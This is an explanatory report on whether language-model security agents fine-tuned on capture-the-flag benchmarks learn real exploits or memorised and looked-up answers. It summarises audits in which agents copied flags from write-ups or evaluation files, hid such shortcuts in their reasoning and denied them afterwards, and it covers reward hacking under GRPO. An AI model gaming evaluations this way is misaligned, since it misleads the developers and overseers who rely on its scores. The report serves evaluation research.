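# Whether fine-tuned language-model agents learn reusable exploits or memorised answers on security benchmarks

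## Security agents, flags and fine-tuning

A security agent is a large language model connected to tools for probing and attacking computer systems, usually a command line and sometimes a web browser or debugger. Security firms want such agents for penetration testing, where a company pays someone to break into its systems before a criminal does. Governments and AI developers want to know how capable the agents are, since criminals can use them too. Most evaluations use deliberately vulnerable practice systems, and several research groups now also train agents on them. The trained agents usually score higher, but it is harder to establish why. The model may have learned a technique that also works on unfamiliar systems, or it may have learned answers and habits that help only on the practice systems.

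### A run against an invented shop

Suppose someone builds a small online lamp shop as a security exercise. A customer who buys a lamp gets a receipt page whose address ends in the order number. The server looks up the receipt by this number without checking that the receipt belongs to the person requesting it, which is a type of broken access control. The builder has put a secret string in the notes of order number 1, which belongs to the shop's owner and which no customer should be able to read.

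The agent is given the web address of an online shop and told to find a secret string. It loads the front page, opens an account and buys a lamp. The address of the receipt page ends in 4017. When the agent changes this to 4016, it sees another customer's receipt and concludes that the site doesn't check who owns a receipt. It reasons that the shop's owner probably placed the earliest orders, so it requests receipt 1, finds the string there and submits it.

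That is one run, and the full record of its reasoning, actions and outputs is the trace. A program called the harness carries out the model's actions. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) describes the cycle as act, execute, update: the model writes a response containing an action, the harness performs the action on the target, and the output goes into the agent's memory before the next step. That memory can be short; the *Cybench* agent saw only its initial instructions and the last three exchanges. A run ends when the agent submits an answer or exhausts its budget, which researchers may set in turns or in money. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) allowed 40 turns, and *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) allowed three dollars of model use.

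The secret string is called a flag, and the exercise is a capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge, a format human hackers have competed in since the 1990s. Flags suit automatic scoring because they are hard to guess and a program can instantly compare the submitted string with the stored one. This report calls that comparison flag matching.

Four public benchmarks recur in the research:

- **InterCode-CTF** has 100 tasks, which Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues (2023), in *InterCode*, took from picoCTF, a practice site for high-school students.
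- **NYU CTF Bench** has 200 challenges from the student competition CSAW, held by New York University. Shao, Jancheska and colleagues (2024), in *NYU CTF Bench*, drew them from the years 2017 to 2023.
- **Cybench** has 40 professional-level tasks from four competitions held between 2022 and 2024. The first human team to solve the easiest needed two minutes, and the hardest took almost 25 hours.
- **CyberGym** has no flags. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *CyberGym*, collected 1,507 past vulnerabilities in 188 real software projects from OSS-Fuzz, Google's automated bug-finding service. The agent has to write a proof of concept (PoC), an input that triggers the vulnerability, and the scoring program runs it.

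Researchers sometimes run fewer tasks than a benchmark nominally contains, because old challenges break. Zhuo and colleagues could use only 91 of the InterCode-CTF tasks and 192 from NYU CTF Bench, so two percentages reported for the same benchmark may be based on different numbers of tasks.

Some of these tests are already too easy for the strongest commercial models. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview solved all 35 of the Cybench challenges that Anthropic ran, according to *Section 3*, a transcription of the cyber part of Mythos Preview's system card (the safety document that accompanies a model). The training experiments mostly use much smaller models with downloadable weights, which had plenty of room to improve. In Zhuo and colleagues' tests, the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 solved 5% of Cybench before training.

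### Training on runs

Fine-tuning means further training of a model that has already learned language, code and a good deal about security from a very large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simplest form. Developers collect traces, often from a stronger "teacher" model, and adjust the "student" model so that its next output at each point in a trace is closer to what the trace contains. The student learns to imitate unnecessary steps as readily as the ones that solve the task.

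In rejection sampling fine-tuning, models attempt the challenges many times, the developers discard the failed runs, and the student model learns to imitate the rest. Zhuo and colleagues kept only runs that had captured a flag, with at most two per challenge so that easy challenges would not dominate the training set.

In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own attempts, including bad ones. An automatic check scores every run, and training makes the choices in high-scoring runs more likely and those in low-scoring runs less likely. When the score comes from a check such as flag matching rather than from human ratings, researchers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A common version is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which scores each run relative to other runs at the same task. In 2024, Shao and colleagues anticipated using CTF challenges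 this way, noting that a model could attempt them repeatedly with success as the training signal.

Researchers often use these methods in sequence. Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, began with SFT because reinforcement learning needs some successful runs to reinforce, and a small untrained model may produce too few. They then moved to reinforcement learning because a model trained only by imitation performs poorly in situations its demonstrations didn't cover. He, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing*, reviewed 81 papers and concluded that reinforcement learning also lets agents find attack strategies that no human demonstration contained.

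Rejection sampling and flag-based reinforcement learning both judge a run by whether it ends with the flag, and, as Milner and colleagues point out for CTF-Dojo, nobody examines the steps that led there before they become training material. If fifty successful runs against the lamp shop all end with a request for order number 1, a student could learn either to look for a record that the server returns without checking whose it is, or to request order number 1. Both lessons fit all fifty runs, and both earn full reward as long as the training shop stays the same.

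### Four ways to earn the point

If a trained agent is tested on the lamp shop and submits the correct flag, it scores one point under flag matching, however it obtained the flag.

The agent may have produced a **recalled answer**. If the shop featured in a public competition, players will have published write-ups that explain the solution and often include the flag. When the model's training data contains these pages, the benchmark is contaminated, and the agent can submit the flag without loading the shop. It may also recall the solution but not the flag, and follow the steps in the write-up.

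A **looked-up answer** comes from outside the model during the run. The agent searches the web for the shop's name, finds the write-up and copies the flag. *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) argues for keeping this separate from contamination, and the distinction matters because the remedies differ. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) notes that choosing challenges newer than the model prevents recall but does not stop agents from searching for the answer. Its staff found agents searching for Cybench flags and walkthroughs, and estimated that cheating had produced the solution in at least 0.3% of Cybench logs. Cutting the internet connection does not fully solve the problem either, because in one Cybench task the solution string was in a configuration file that the agents could open.

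Searching is legitimate in itself. Human players do it routinely, and Lee and colleagues regard a search for relevant techniques as a normal part of solving a challenge. An agent that reads about missing ownership checks must still work out how to attack the shop, but a write-up of the shop challenge gives it the answer.

With a **memorised solve path**, the agent does attack the shop. It has learned in training to open an account, buy something and request order number 1, and this routine gets the flag from the server. But if the exercise's author moves the flag to order 212, or replaces the order numbers with random codes, the routine fails and the agent has nothing else to try.

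A **reusable exploit** still works after those changes because the agent has learned to notice how a site labels its records, test whether the server checks ownership, and use what it sees to choose which record to request.

Reading the traces carefully is usually enough to detect recall and lookup, because the flag appears before any attack or comes from the wrong place. But a memorised path and a reusable exploit may leave identical traces on the lamp shop. Distinguishing them requires testing the agent on a changed target, and even then the difference is one of degree, since an agent might cope with a moved flag and still fail on random codes.

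### Why the route matters

People use these scores to make decisions. Zhang and colleagues built Cybench for policymakers and model developers who want to quantify cyber risk, and the developers of Claude, Kimi and GLM have reported CyberGym results in their system cards. These readers care about other systems, such as a hospital's booking site with the same missing check as the lamp shop. That site has no write-up and no planted flag. Recalling the lamp shop's flag would not help an agent attack the site or assist a tester hired by the hospital, but having the reusable exploit would help it do both.

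Lookup is hard to classify because it only sometimes demonstrates a useful skill. Much real software stays unpatched long after someone has published its flaws, so an agent that can find a public description of a flaw and apply it to a live target has a skill that attackers would value. An agent that only copies a flag from a web page has not demonstrated that skill.

Treating every high score as memorisation would also be a mistake, because a developer who dismisses a real gain as contamination may release a model that is more dangerous than its safety documents state. It is therefore useful to measure how well a trained agent's improvement holds as targets become less like those it was trained on.

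### A ladder of tests

Four kinds of test, each further from the training targets than the last, can roughly show whether an agent has learned a reusable exploit or memorised answers. To see what passing each test would prove, suppose the agent has trained on the invented lamp shop and on other sites with missing ownership checks.

**A new flag on the same target.** The author replaces the secret string and leaves everything else unchanged. To pass, the agent must get the new string from the server during this run. This rules out a recalled or copied flag but little else, since a remembered write-up or memorised path still leads to order number 1. Some challenges support this test by design because they generate a flag at start-up, and Zhuo and colleagues used a fresh flag for every training run on such challenges. Other challenges store a fixed flag, so an agent that remembers the string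 can still pass.

A new instance of a trained vulnerability family has the same kind of weakness as the training tasks but different names, values and layout. For example, the agent might get a clinic's website where patients download appointment letters by reference code. The same check is missing, but the codes are random and the one the agent needs appears on a staff page, so requesting number 1 achieves nothing. A pass shows that the agent can find the weakness in unfamiliar surroundings and adapt the attack to it, which should be the minimum requirement for calling an exploit reusable.

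How much a test on new instances proves depends on how much they differ from the training instances. Researchers usually make instances by procedural generation, filling templates with randomised details. If the template changes only a shop's name and stock, an agent that has memorised the path still gets full marks. Normann and colleagues varied more than such details. In one of their families of environments, the agent abuses a system program that an administrator has given too much privilege. Training used 24 such programs and validation used three others, so the agent had to work out an abuse it had not practised.

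The shop's receipts are now properly protected, but its search box puts whatever a visitor types straight into a database query. This family of vulnerability was absent from training, so nothing the agent practised applies directly. If training has improved results here, the agent has learned something more general than one technique, perhaps how to survey a site and investigate anything unusual.

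This test depends on whether the model improved. Textbooks cover flaws of this sort extensively, and so did the model's earlier training, so it might pass without any help from the security training. The same model therefore has to be tested on the same target before and after fine-tuning. That comparison is good practice in all four tests, but in this one a pass means very little without it. Normann and colleagues withheld one family completely, a way of escaping from a software container, and they report it separately as a stress test.

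In a different kind of security task, the agent receives the source code of an image library and a short description of a memory error, and must write a file that makes the library crash. The task has no website, account or flag. An improvement on it after practice on web shops would suggest that the practice had strengthened abilities used in most technical work, such as reading program output closely or recovering from a failed attempt.

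However, failure is weak evidence of memorisation, since many competent human web testers could not write that file either. Transfer is hard even between neighbouring fields. Wang and colleagues tested models that other groups had fine-tuned for software engineering, where the usual task is to repair a reported bug, and none solved more than 2% of CyberGym.

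## What each training method rewards

The formulas behind rejection sampling fine-tuning and GRPO show how each method treats a flag that the agent remembered instead of capturing.

### The two objectives

At each step of a run, a language model assigns a probability to every action it could take next, given the task and everything that has happened so far. Rejection sampling fine-tuning raises the log-probability of every action in the runs that passed the check. In symbols, it maximises

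$$\sum_i r_i \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_{i,t} \mid h_{i,t})$$

where $a_{i,t}$ is the action at step $t$ of run $i$, $h_{i,t}$ is the history up to that step, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the model gives the action. The reward $r_i$ is 1 if the run passed and 0 if it failed. Failed runs drop out of the sum, so the model doesn't learn to avoid what went wrong in them.

GRPO does use the failures. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it for mathematics problems. The model attempts the same task $G$ times, and each run gets an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation:

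$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Training makes the actions in a run more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. A clipping rule limits how far one update can move any probability, and a penalty keeps the model close to where it started.

When the only score comes at the end of a run, GRPO gives every token (word fragment) the model writes the same advantage. If an agent wastes thirty turns and then captures the flag in the next ten, GRPO reinforces all forty. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a version that scores each step, but it needs a second model that can judge the steps.

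The same paper shows that supervised fine-tuning, rejection sampling and GRPO all use a formula that multiplies the gradient of the log-probability by a coefficient. For rejection sampling the coefficient is 1 or 0, and for GRPO it is essentially the advantage. Under flag matching, both coefficients depend only on whether the submitted string was correct, not on how the agent obtained it.

### Eight runs at the lamp shop

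Suppose the model's training data includes a write-up of the lamp shop, and the model makes eight runs. It submits the remembered flag in two runs, exploits the missing ownership check in two others, and fails in the remaining four.

If the shop always has the same flag, four runs earn 1 and four earn 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so GRPO gives each success an advantage of (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1 and each failure −1. It therefore reinforces recalling the flag as strongly as exploiting the shop.

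Now suppose the shop draws a fresh flag for each run. The remembered string is wrong, and only the two exploits succeed. The mean falls to 0.25 and the standard deviation to about 0.43. The exploits get about +1.73 and the other six runs about −0.58, so training now discourages recall along with the ordinary failures. (Some implementations use the sample standard deviation, which gives +1.62 for the exploits.)

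Rejection sampling also fails to distinguish exploits from recalled answers. With the fixed flag, four runs succeed, two through exploits and two through recall. Zhuo and colleagues kept at most two successes per challenge. If the developer applies that cap by choosing two at random, the chance of keeping at least one recalled answer is 5/6, because only one of the six possible pairs consists of both exploits. With fresh flags, only the two exploits succeed, so the developer keeps no recalled answers.

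GRPO makes recall a bigger problem on hard challenges. If one run in a group of eight recalls a fixed flag and the other seven fail, the recalled answer gets an advantage of about +2.65. Li, Wang and colleagues (*Audit Where Hacks Pay*, 2026) studied the same effect in models that learn to cheat on programming tests. They started from a model that cheated in about a quarter of its runs, applied a stricter check to about a third of the passing runs, and penalised the cheats they caught. When they checked the groups with the fewest passes first, cheating fell close to zero within about ten training steps. When they checked groups in random order, with the same penalty and budget rule, 36% to 52% of runs cheated late in training.

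Their analysis also shows a limit of fresh flags. If every success in a group came from recall, a fresh flag turns all eight rewards into zeros. The advantages are then also zero, so the update neither strengthens nor weakens recall. To weaken recall in such a group, the developer would have to score a wrong remembered flag below an ordinary failure.

A run can succeed with a memorised solve path even when the flag is fresh. If one of the two exploiting runs only followed the memorised routine of requesting order number 1, it would still read the new flag from the server and get the same +1.73 advantage as the other. If the flag moves to another order, the run that worked out where to look is the only success among eight, with an advantage of about +2.65, against −0.38 for the rest. It is also the only run that rejection sampling would keep.

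The table shows which changes defeat each way of earning the point.

| Way of earning the point | New flag, same target | No outside access during the run | New instance of the same family | New vulnerability family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled answer | Defeats a remembered flag, but not remembered steps | No effect | Defeats it | Defeats it |
| Looked-up answer | Defeats a copied flag, but not copied steps | Defeats it, unless the answer is in a file the agent can open | Defeats it, if nobody has published a solution | Defeats it, if nobody has published a solution |
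| Memorised solve path | No effect | No effect | Defeats it, if the change affects a detail the path relies on | Defeats it |
| Reusable exploit | No effect | No effect | No effect | Usually defeats it |

### Whether imitation memorises

In the lamp shop example, the choice of flags and instances matters more than the choice between imitation and reinforcement learning. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) give more weight to the training method in their widely cited paper, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They first trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B with supervised fine-tuning, then continued from that checkpoint with either more supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, using equal compute for each.

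"SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes" compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on two tasks whose rules changed between training and testing. The first task was to combine four playing cards into an equation that equals 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, and the prompt stated the rule each time. Under the new rule, reinforcement learning raised success from 11.5% to 15.0%, while further supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 3.4%. The second task was to follow directions through city streets, with compass directions in training and left and right in the test. Reinforcement learning raised the share of correct steps from 80.8% to 91.8%, while supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 1.3%.

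The paper's title overstates these results. The gain on the card game is small. Reinforcement learning failed completely without the initial supervised stage, because the base model's rambling answers made it impossible to extract a usable reward. It also could not fix a checkpoint that supervised fine-tuning had overfitted to the training rule.

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) reproduced the collapse and identified its cause in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*. They used Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, and their training prompts always called the moves up, down, left and right. When the test prompt renamed the moves 1, 2, 3 and 4, a fine-tuned Qwen model's success rate fell from 98% to zero. The researchers then tested a version whose prompt asked for numbers but whose scoring accepted only the old words, and the model scored 93%. The model could still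 solve the puzzles, but it had learned to ignore the part of the prompt that never changed in training.

Giving the moves different names in each training example raised success with unfamiliar names to between 84% and 92%. When the demonstrations also included written reasoning, success reached at least 97%, compared with 55% to 76% for reinforcement learning. Models trained this way solved 40% of the hardest puzzles, compared with 10% for reinforcement learning. Some of the comparisons are weak, since the Llama model trained with reinforcement learning solved only 43% of even the ordinary puzzles. The reasoning demonstrations also came from a model that had itself been trained with reinforcement learning, so the gains cannot be credited to imitation alone.

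Stopping training too early can make imitation look less effective than it is. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 mathematics solutions with long reasoning, filtered for correct answers. Scores in several other fields fell at first, then recovered and rose above their starting levels. After eight passes through the data, the model's score on a coding benchmark had risen from 37.5% to 55.1%. Training on reasoning from a simple arithmetic game also raised the coding score, to 43.8%, which suggests that habits such as checking and backtracking carried over. Weaker models mostly copied the length of the reasoning and gained little.

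Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, identified another imbalance: the two methods usually train on different amounts of data. Reinforcement learning in their set-up sampled eight answers per problem, while supervised fine-tuning usually uses one. Training on mathematics with reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B's average on twelve general reasoning tests from 33.8 to 43.8, and supervised fine-tuning on one correct answer per problem did worse. With as many correct answers as reinforcement learning had found, about 39,000, supervised fine-tuning nearly caught up. It matched reinforcement learning when the researchers added about 98,000 incorrect answers to equalise the total number of answers, and surpassed it when they took a tenth of the data from a larger model. The other nine tenths came from the model trained with reinforcement learning,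 so the supervised result again depended partly on reinforcement learning.

Hou and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to unusual solution methods that only the larger datasets covered. This is one argument against capping the number of traces per challenge, since a cap may discard the rare solutions that transfer best.

Simple rejection sampling, which trains only on correct samples, can also come close to reinforcement learning. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) found it competitive with GRPO in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*. However, *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), which concerns models that process images, accepts that reinforcement learning has an advantage and tries to close the gap by filtering the supervised data. A survey, *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), reports evidence on both sides of the dispute.

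Supervised fine-tuning tends to make a model memorise whatever stays constant in the training data, but the model can generalise well when the data varies. The claim that supervised fine-tuning leads to memorisation is therefore not true in general. If a developer collects fifty traces that all request order number 1, the model will probably memorise that path, mostly because the traces don't vary.

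### Amplifying what pretraining left

Reinforcement learning has a different weakness, which is that it needs occasional successes to reinforce. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested how far this limits it by comparing models before and after reinforcement learning on pass@k, the share of problems solved in at least one of k attempts. The trained models did better with a single attempt, but the original models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, the original version of a 32-billion-parameter model was about 9% ahead at 128 attempts.

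Lucky guesses could explain such a result, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The untrained model answered 25 of these correctly, and for 24 of them it produced at least one sound derivation. The researchers concluded that training made good solutions more frequent without adding new ones. Training a model to imitate a stronger one did add new solutions, which is nearly the opposite of the slogan about memorising and generalising.

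Nobody outside the developer knows exactly what data a commercial model was pretrained on, so Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, pretrained small models from scratch on known mixtures of mathematics data. Each dataset had a recognisable style, so the researchers could trace an answer to its origin. Reinforcement learning quickly made the models answer in the style of one dataset and suppressed the others. In one experiment, 62% of answers before reinforcement learning followed one style and 28% followed a more accurate one. Training settled on the more accurate style. When the researchers doubled the pretraining data in the less accurate style, training settled on that style instead and overall accuracy fell. Some learning also transferred, as practice on easier problems improved results on harder ones.

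Pretraining may leave a security agent with both a memorised flag and the knowledge needed for an exploit. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found evidence that later training can amplify recall in mathematics. They showed Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a popular benchmark. The model reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems and answered 53.6% correctly despite the missing text. The corresponding figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newer benchmark, the Qwen model completed none of the problems.

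The researchers then trained the models with rewards decided by a coin flip. These rewards contain no information about mathematics, but the Qwen model's MATH-500 score still rose noticeably. Part of the increase only restored performance the model already had when prompted without its usual chat formatting. Wu and colleagues attribute the rest to memorised answers and to GRPO's clipping rule. In their example, the rule allows a token's probability to rise by at most 20% in one update. For a token already at 85%, that ceiling is 102%, so the rule never limits its rise. Random rewards push the token up and down equally often, but clipping limits only the large falls. Tokens that already have a high probability, including those that make up memorised answers, therefore become even more likely.

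The researchers then generated new arithmetic problems with five or ten steps, so that the model could not have memorised the answers, and used 700 for training and 300 for validation. Random rewards now gave no reliable improvement, and inverted rewards quickly ruined performance. With correct rewards, the Qwen model improved steadily and surpassed its untrained version's best-of-16 score. Training therefore seems to have done more than amplify existing abilities, although 16 attempts may be too few to show the crossover that Yue and colleagues found.

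In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a Qwen model trained with such uninformative rewards and traced its retrieval of memorised answers to a few middle layers. They could strengthen or suppress this retrieval by scaling particular neurons. They found no comparable mechanism in Llama, but Qwen3-8B showed the same signs of contamination as the older Qwen model. Zhuo and colleagues trained their security agents from Qwen3 models, as did Normann and colleagues. The mathematics results don't establish that these models have memorised CTF flags, but they are a good reason to check for memorisation before attributing a higher score to skill.

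### What changes over many steps

Most of these experiments score a single written answer, whereas a security agent receives new information from its target after every action. The limit that Yue and colleagues found could therefore be weaker for security agents, and they suggest interaction over many turns as one way reinforcement learning might go further. An untrained model may know each action in an attack and still almost never complete the whole sequence. Wu and colleagues' arithmetic experiment supports the idea that training could help with this, since it turned accurate single calculations into accurate chains of them.

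Small improvements per step also add up over a long task. Suppose an agent must get ten steps right in a row and cannot recover from a mistake. At the 80.8% accuracy per step that Chu and colleagues measured before reinforcement learning, it would finish about 12% of the time. At the 91.8% they measured afterwards, it would finish about 43% of the time. So a large rise in completed tasks can come from somewhat more reliable execution of steps the model already knew. Real agents can often recover from errors, and feedback seems to help them generalise. When Chu and colleagues let the model check and revise its answer up to ten times during training, success under the unfamiliar card rule rose by 5.99 percentage points, compared with 0.48 for a single check with the same amount of computation.

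Length can also favour recall. GRPO's original formula divides each run's contribution by its number of tokens, so a short recalled answer is reinforced more per token than a long exploit with the same advantage. A bonus for finishing quickly, which Normann and colleagues tried as part of their reward, would favour recall further if the flag were fixed. Their check used a new random secret in every run, so a memorised one would fail.

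Supervised fine-tuning can leave an agent with a habit that blocks later reinforcement learning. For example, if the demonstrations have taught the agent to request order number 1 and almost nothing else, all eight runs on a new shop with random order codes make the same useless request and earn zero reward. GRPO learns from differences in reward between runs, so it leaves the agent unchanged.

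## How agents obtain the flags they submit

The lamp-shop example assumed that two of eight runs recalled the flag. Milner and colleagues studied how often real agents submit flags they did not get by solving the challenge. They ran six models on 240 challenges and traced each flag to its origin. Three of the models came from American companies (Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8) and three from Chinese ones (Qwen 3.7 Max, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM 5.2). The models made 1,435 attempts, about one each per challenge, and 1,056 of these produced a valid flag.

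The challenges came from four benchmarks: InterCode-CTF, Cybench, a set from the commercial hacking-practice site Hack The Box, and CTFTiny. In *Towards Effective Offensive Security LLM Agents*, Shao, Rani and colleagues (2025) selected CTFTiny's 50 challenges from NYU CTF Bench to make experiments cheaper. They judged difficulty by how many of 12 earlier agent set-ups had solved each challenge, and avoided trivial and near-impossible ones.

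### From a trace to an origin

Milner and colleagues' auditing tool, CTF-Abacus, first puts the trace in order. The agents ran on a system in which a planner model delegates work to executor models, so the tool inserts each executor's steps at the point where the planner delegated the work. A step is a tool call and its output. Reasoning-only messages don't count as steps, but the tool keeps them because a flag may appear there first.

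A judge model then gives each step two labels. The first is the phase of a penetration test: preparation, information gathering, vulnerability analysis, exploitation, or actions taken after breaking in. The second is a specific technique from a published catalogue, such as OWASP's guide to testing websites.

Next, CTF-Abacus finds where the flag first appears in the trace, where the agent submits it, and which step, if any, first exploits a real weakness in the target. A string search can find the flag, but a model reads the trace to identify the exploitation step because that takes judgement, especially as the tool has no reference solutions.

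A flag's origin depends on where it first appeared and what came before it. At the lamp shop, an agent that changes 4017 to 4016 and sees a stranger's receipt has exploited the site. If it then reads the flag in receipt 1, CTF-Abacus labels the run a genuine solve. If the builder had also left the flag in the front page's source code, an agent that found it there would have taken it from the target without attacking anything. Milner and colleagues call this an undemonstrated exploit, though "exposed flag" is a plainer name.

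A flag that first appears in an outside source is a looked-up answer. If the flag appears only in the agent's reasoning, a human reviewer decides whether the agent recalled it or derived it, for example by decoding a scrambled message in its reasoning instead of running a program.

Two judges, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.6 Sol, labelled the runs separately, which guards against a judge favouring agents from its own model family. The main results use Claude's labels. Security researchers also re-judged 92 runs without seeing the tool's verdicts, and agreed with 93.5% of the genuine-solve labels and 86.7% of the exposed-flag labels. If these rates held for all 1,056 flags and the researchers were always right, about 50 genuine solves would become exposed flags and about 20 exposed flags would become genuine solves, so the share of genuine solves would fall only from 73% to 70%.

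### More exposed flags than remembered ones

The table gives the origins of the 1,056 flags.

| First appearance | What the audit found | Origin | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | An exploitation step came first | Genuine solve | 770 | 72.9% |
| Target | No exploitation step | Exposed | 151 | 14.3% |
| Agent's reasoning | The agent worked the flag out | Derived | 115 | 10.9% |
| Agent's reasoning | The agent remembered the flag | Recalled | 9 | 0.9% |
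| Outside source | The agent fetched the answer | Looked up | 8 | 0.8% |
| Agent's reasoning | A leak, a guess or an unclear source | Other | 3 | 0.3% |

Only 17 flags came from recall or lookup. Of the 127 flags that first appeared in reasoning, agents derived 115 and recalled nine. Most of the flags without a demonstrated exploit therefore showed no visible sign of being remembered. More than half were left where agents could reach them without an exploit, because of faults in how people built or packaged the challenges.

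When Milner and colleagues gave credit only for genuine solves, each model's score fell by between 17.4 and 22.6 percentage points. The share of all usable runs that earned credit fell from about 76% to about 55%. This rule gives no credit for derived flags, even when the derivation is sound. In one challenge, all six models worked out the flag in their reasoning and the reviewers accepted every derivation. A human player would have earned the point for doing the same. If derived flags are counted, the overall drop is about 12 percentage points.

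Agents captured between 62% and 87% of flags through verified exploitation, depending on the benchmark. Cybench had the largest share of flags that were neither captured through an exploit nor derived, at 31.0%, compared with 8.6% for CTFTiny. Cybench was also the hardest of the four benchmarks, with agents finding a flag in only about 36% of runs, so difficulty alone doesn't stop agents from taking shortcuts. Scores on InterCode-CTF fell the most under the strict rule, by 29.8 points, because agents found flags there often and many of them came without an exploit.

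The strict rule also changed the order of the models. The rank correlation between the old and new orders was 0.60, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The number of points each model lost varied by at most 5.2, so only models that were originally within 5.2 points of each other could swap places overall. The size of the correction depended much more on the benchmark than on the model.

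Milner and colleagues describe one case of recall and one of lookup in detail. In both, the agent could not reach its target, so it could not have solved the challenge properly. DeepSeek V4 Pro was meant to run a program from InterCode-CTF, but every attempt to download it failed. It then called the challenge "well-known" and produced the flag. Claude Opus 4.8 could not connect to a Cybench website, so it went to the competition organisers' public code repository and found a write-up containing the flag. Training on a broken challenge with a fixed flag would be especially harmful, since every success would come from a shortcut.

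Milner and colleagues tried a simpler audit, which found the command that first produced the flag and classified it by keywords, but it did not work. The detector scored 0.28 on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms and reaches 1 for a perfect detector. It raised an alarm for 29.0% of the unsupported flags and 28.2% of the genuine solves, so an alarm did almost nothing to distinguish them. The same command can appear in both cases. For example, listing the readable text in a program file is an ordinary part of analysis, but it can also reveal a flag that the challenge's author forgot to hide.

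### When agents have a search tool

Lookup is far more common when agents have convenient web access and no rule against using it. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) gave 22 models a web search tool and ran them on 23 medium-difficulty Cybench challenges. When agents received no instruction about cheating, 78 of 210 successful runs (37.1%) involved a shortcut. Agents used web search in almost all the runs in which they tried a shortcut.

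This figure is compatible with the eight lookups in Milner and colleagues' audit because the two teams counted different things. Kouremetis and colleagues marked a run as cheating if the agent searched for the challenge or competition by name, even if it did not download a solution. CTF-Abacus examines where the flag first appeared. An agent that read a write-up and then carried out the attack could count as cheating under the first criterion and as a genuine solve under the second.

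Kouremetis and colleagues also found that many agents take shortcuts they don't need. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 challenges with no rule against shortcuts, but only eight of those runs were clean. When briefly told not to search for the solution or read the flag from the evaluation's own files, it passed 20, all cleanly. Across the models, the average share of challenges solved cleanly rose from 26.1% to 36.0%. Each model attempted each challenge only once per instruction, and the researchers estimate that chance alone could move a model's result by about four challenges. Opus's gain of 12 clean solves is much larger than that, so looking up a flag is poor evidence that an agent lacks the skill to solve the challenge.

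How often agents attempt shortcuts depends heavily on the set-up. GPT-5.4 attempted one in 56.5% of its runs with the search tool and no rule. The same model's rate was 14.1% on the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) own cyber tasks, which set explicit limits, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Guessing seems harmless, since CAISI found that every model it checked had tried to guess Cybench flags, some of them in most of their attempts, and none had ever guessed correctly.

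### Memory that looks like skill

A memorised solve path can pass the audit. If an agent requests order number 1 at the lamp shop out of habit and gets the flag, CTF-Abacus labels the run a genuine solve because the request attacks a real weakness. The same happens if an agent follows steps it remembers from a write-up. The count of nine recalled flags is therefore a lower bound on the number of solves influenced by memory, since it includes only cases where the flag itself came from memory.

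Some flags classed as derived may in fact be recalled. A model that has memorised a flag can write a plausible calculation that leads to it, and a reviewer sees only the calculation. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (2026) describes a cruder version in competition entries, where a script performs reasonable steps towards a solution and then prints a hard-coded flag. The judges could not tell whether the flag came from the documented work or from a public write-up.

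An agent's stated reasoning may not show how it obtained a flag. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that models often took prohibited shortcuts without mentioning them in their reasoning, and did not reliably admit to them when asked afterwards. AISI treats its counts as lower bounds because the automated monitor it used to detect the shortcuts may miss cases.

CTF-Abacus also relies on model judges, which are less reliable on long traces. Kouremetis and colleagues' judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, did well on short traces but missed signs of cheating in traces of more than 100 messages, so they added a pattern search and human review. Keywords are more useful for catching lookups than exposed flags, because a search query that names the competition is itself suspicious. Milner and colleagues acknowledge that on very easy challenges an exploit can look like a shortcut,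 and that even a human reviewer can't always tell which it is.

Milner and colleagues also didn't train any of the agents they audited, so their results describe the behaviour of capable general models on public challenges and don't compare the same model before and after security training. Fine-tuning could make exposed flags a larger share of successes if agents learn to hunt for them, or a smaller share if agents get better at real attacks.

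### Credit for partial progress

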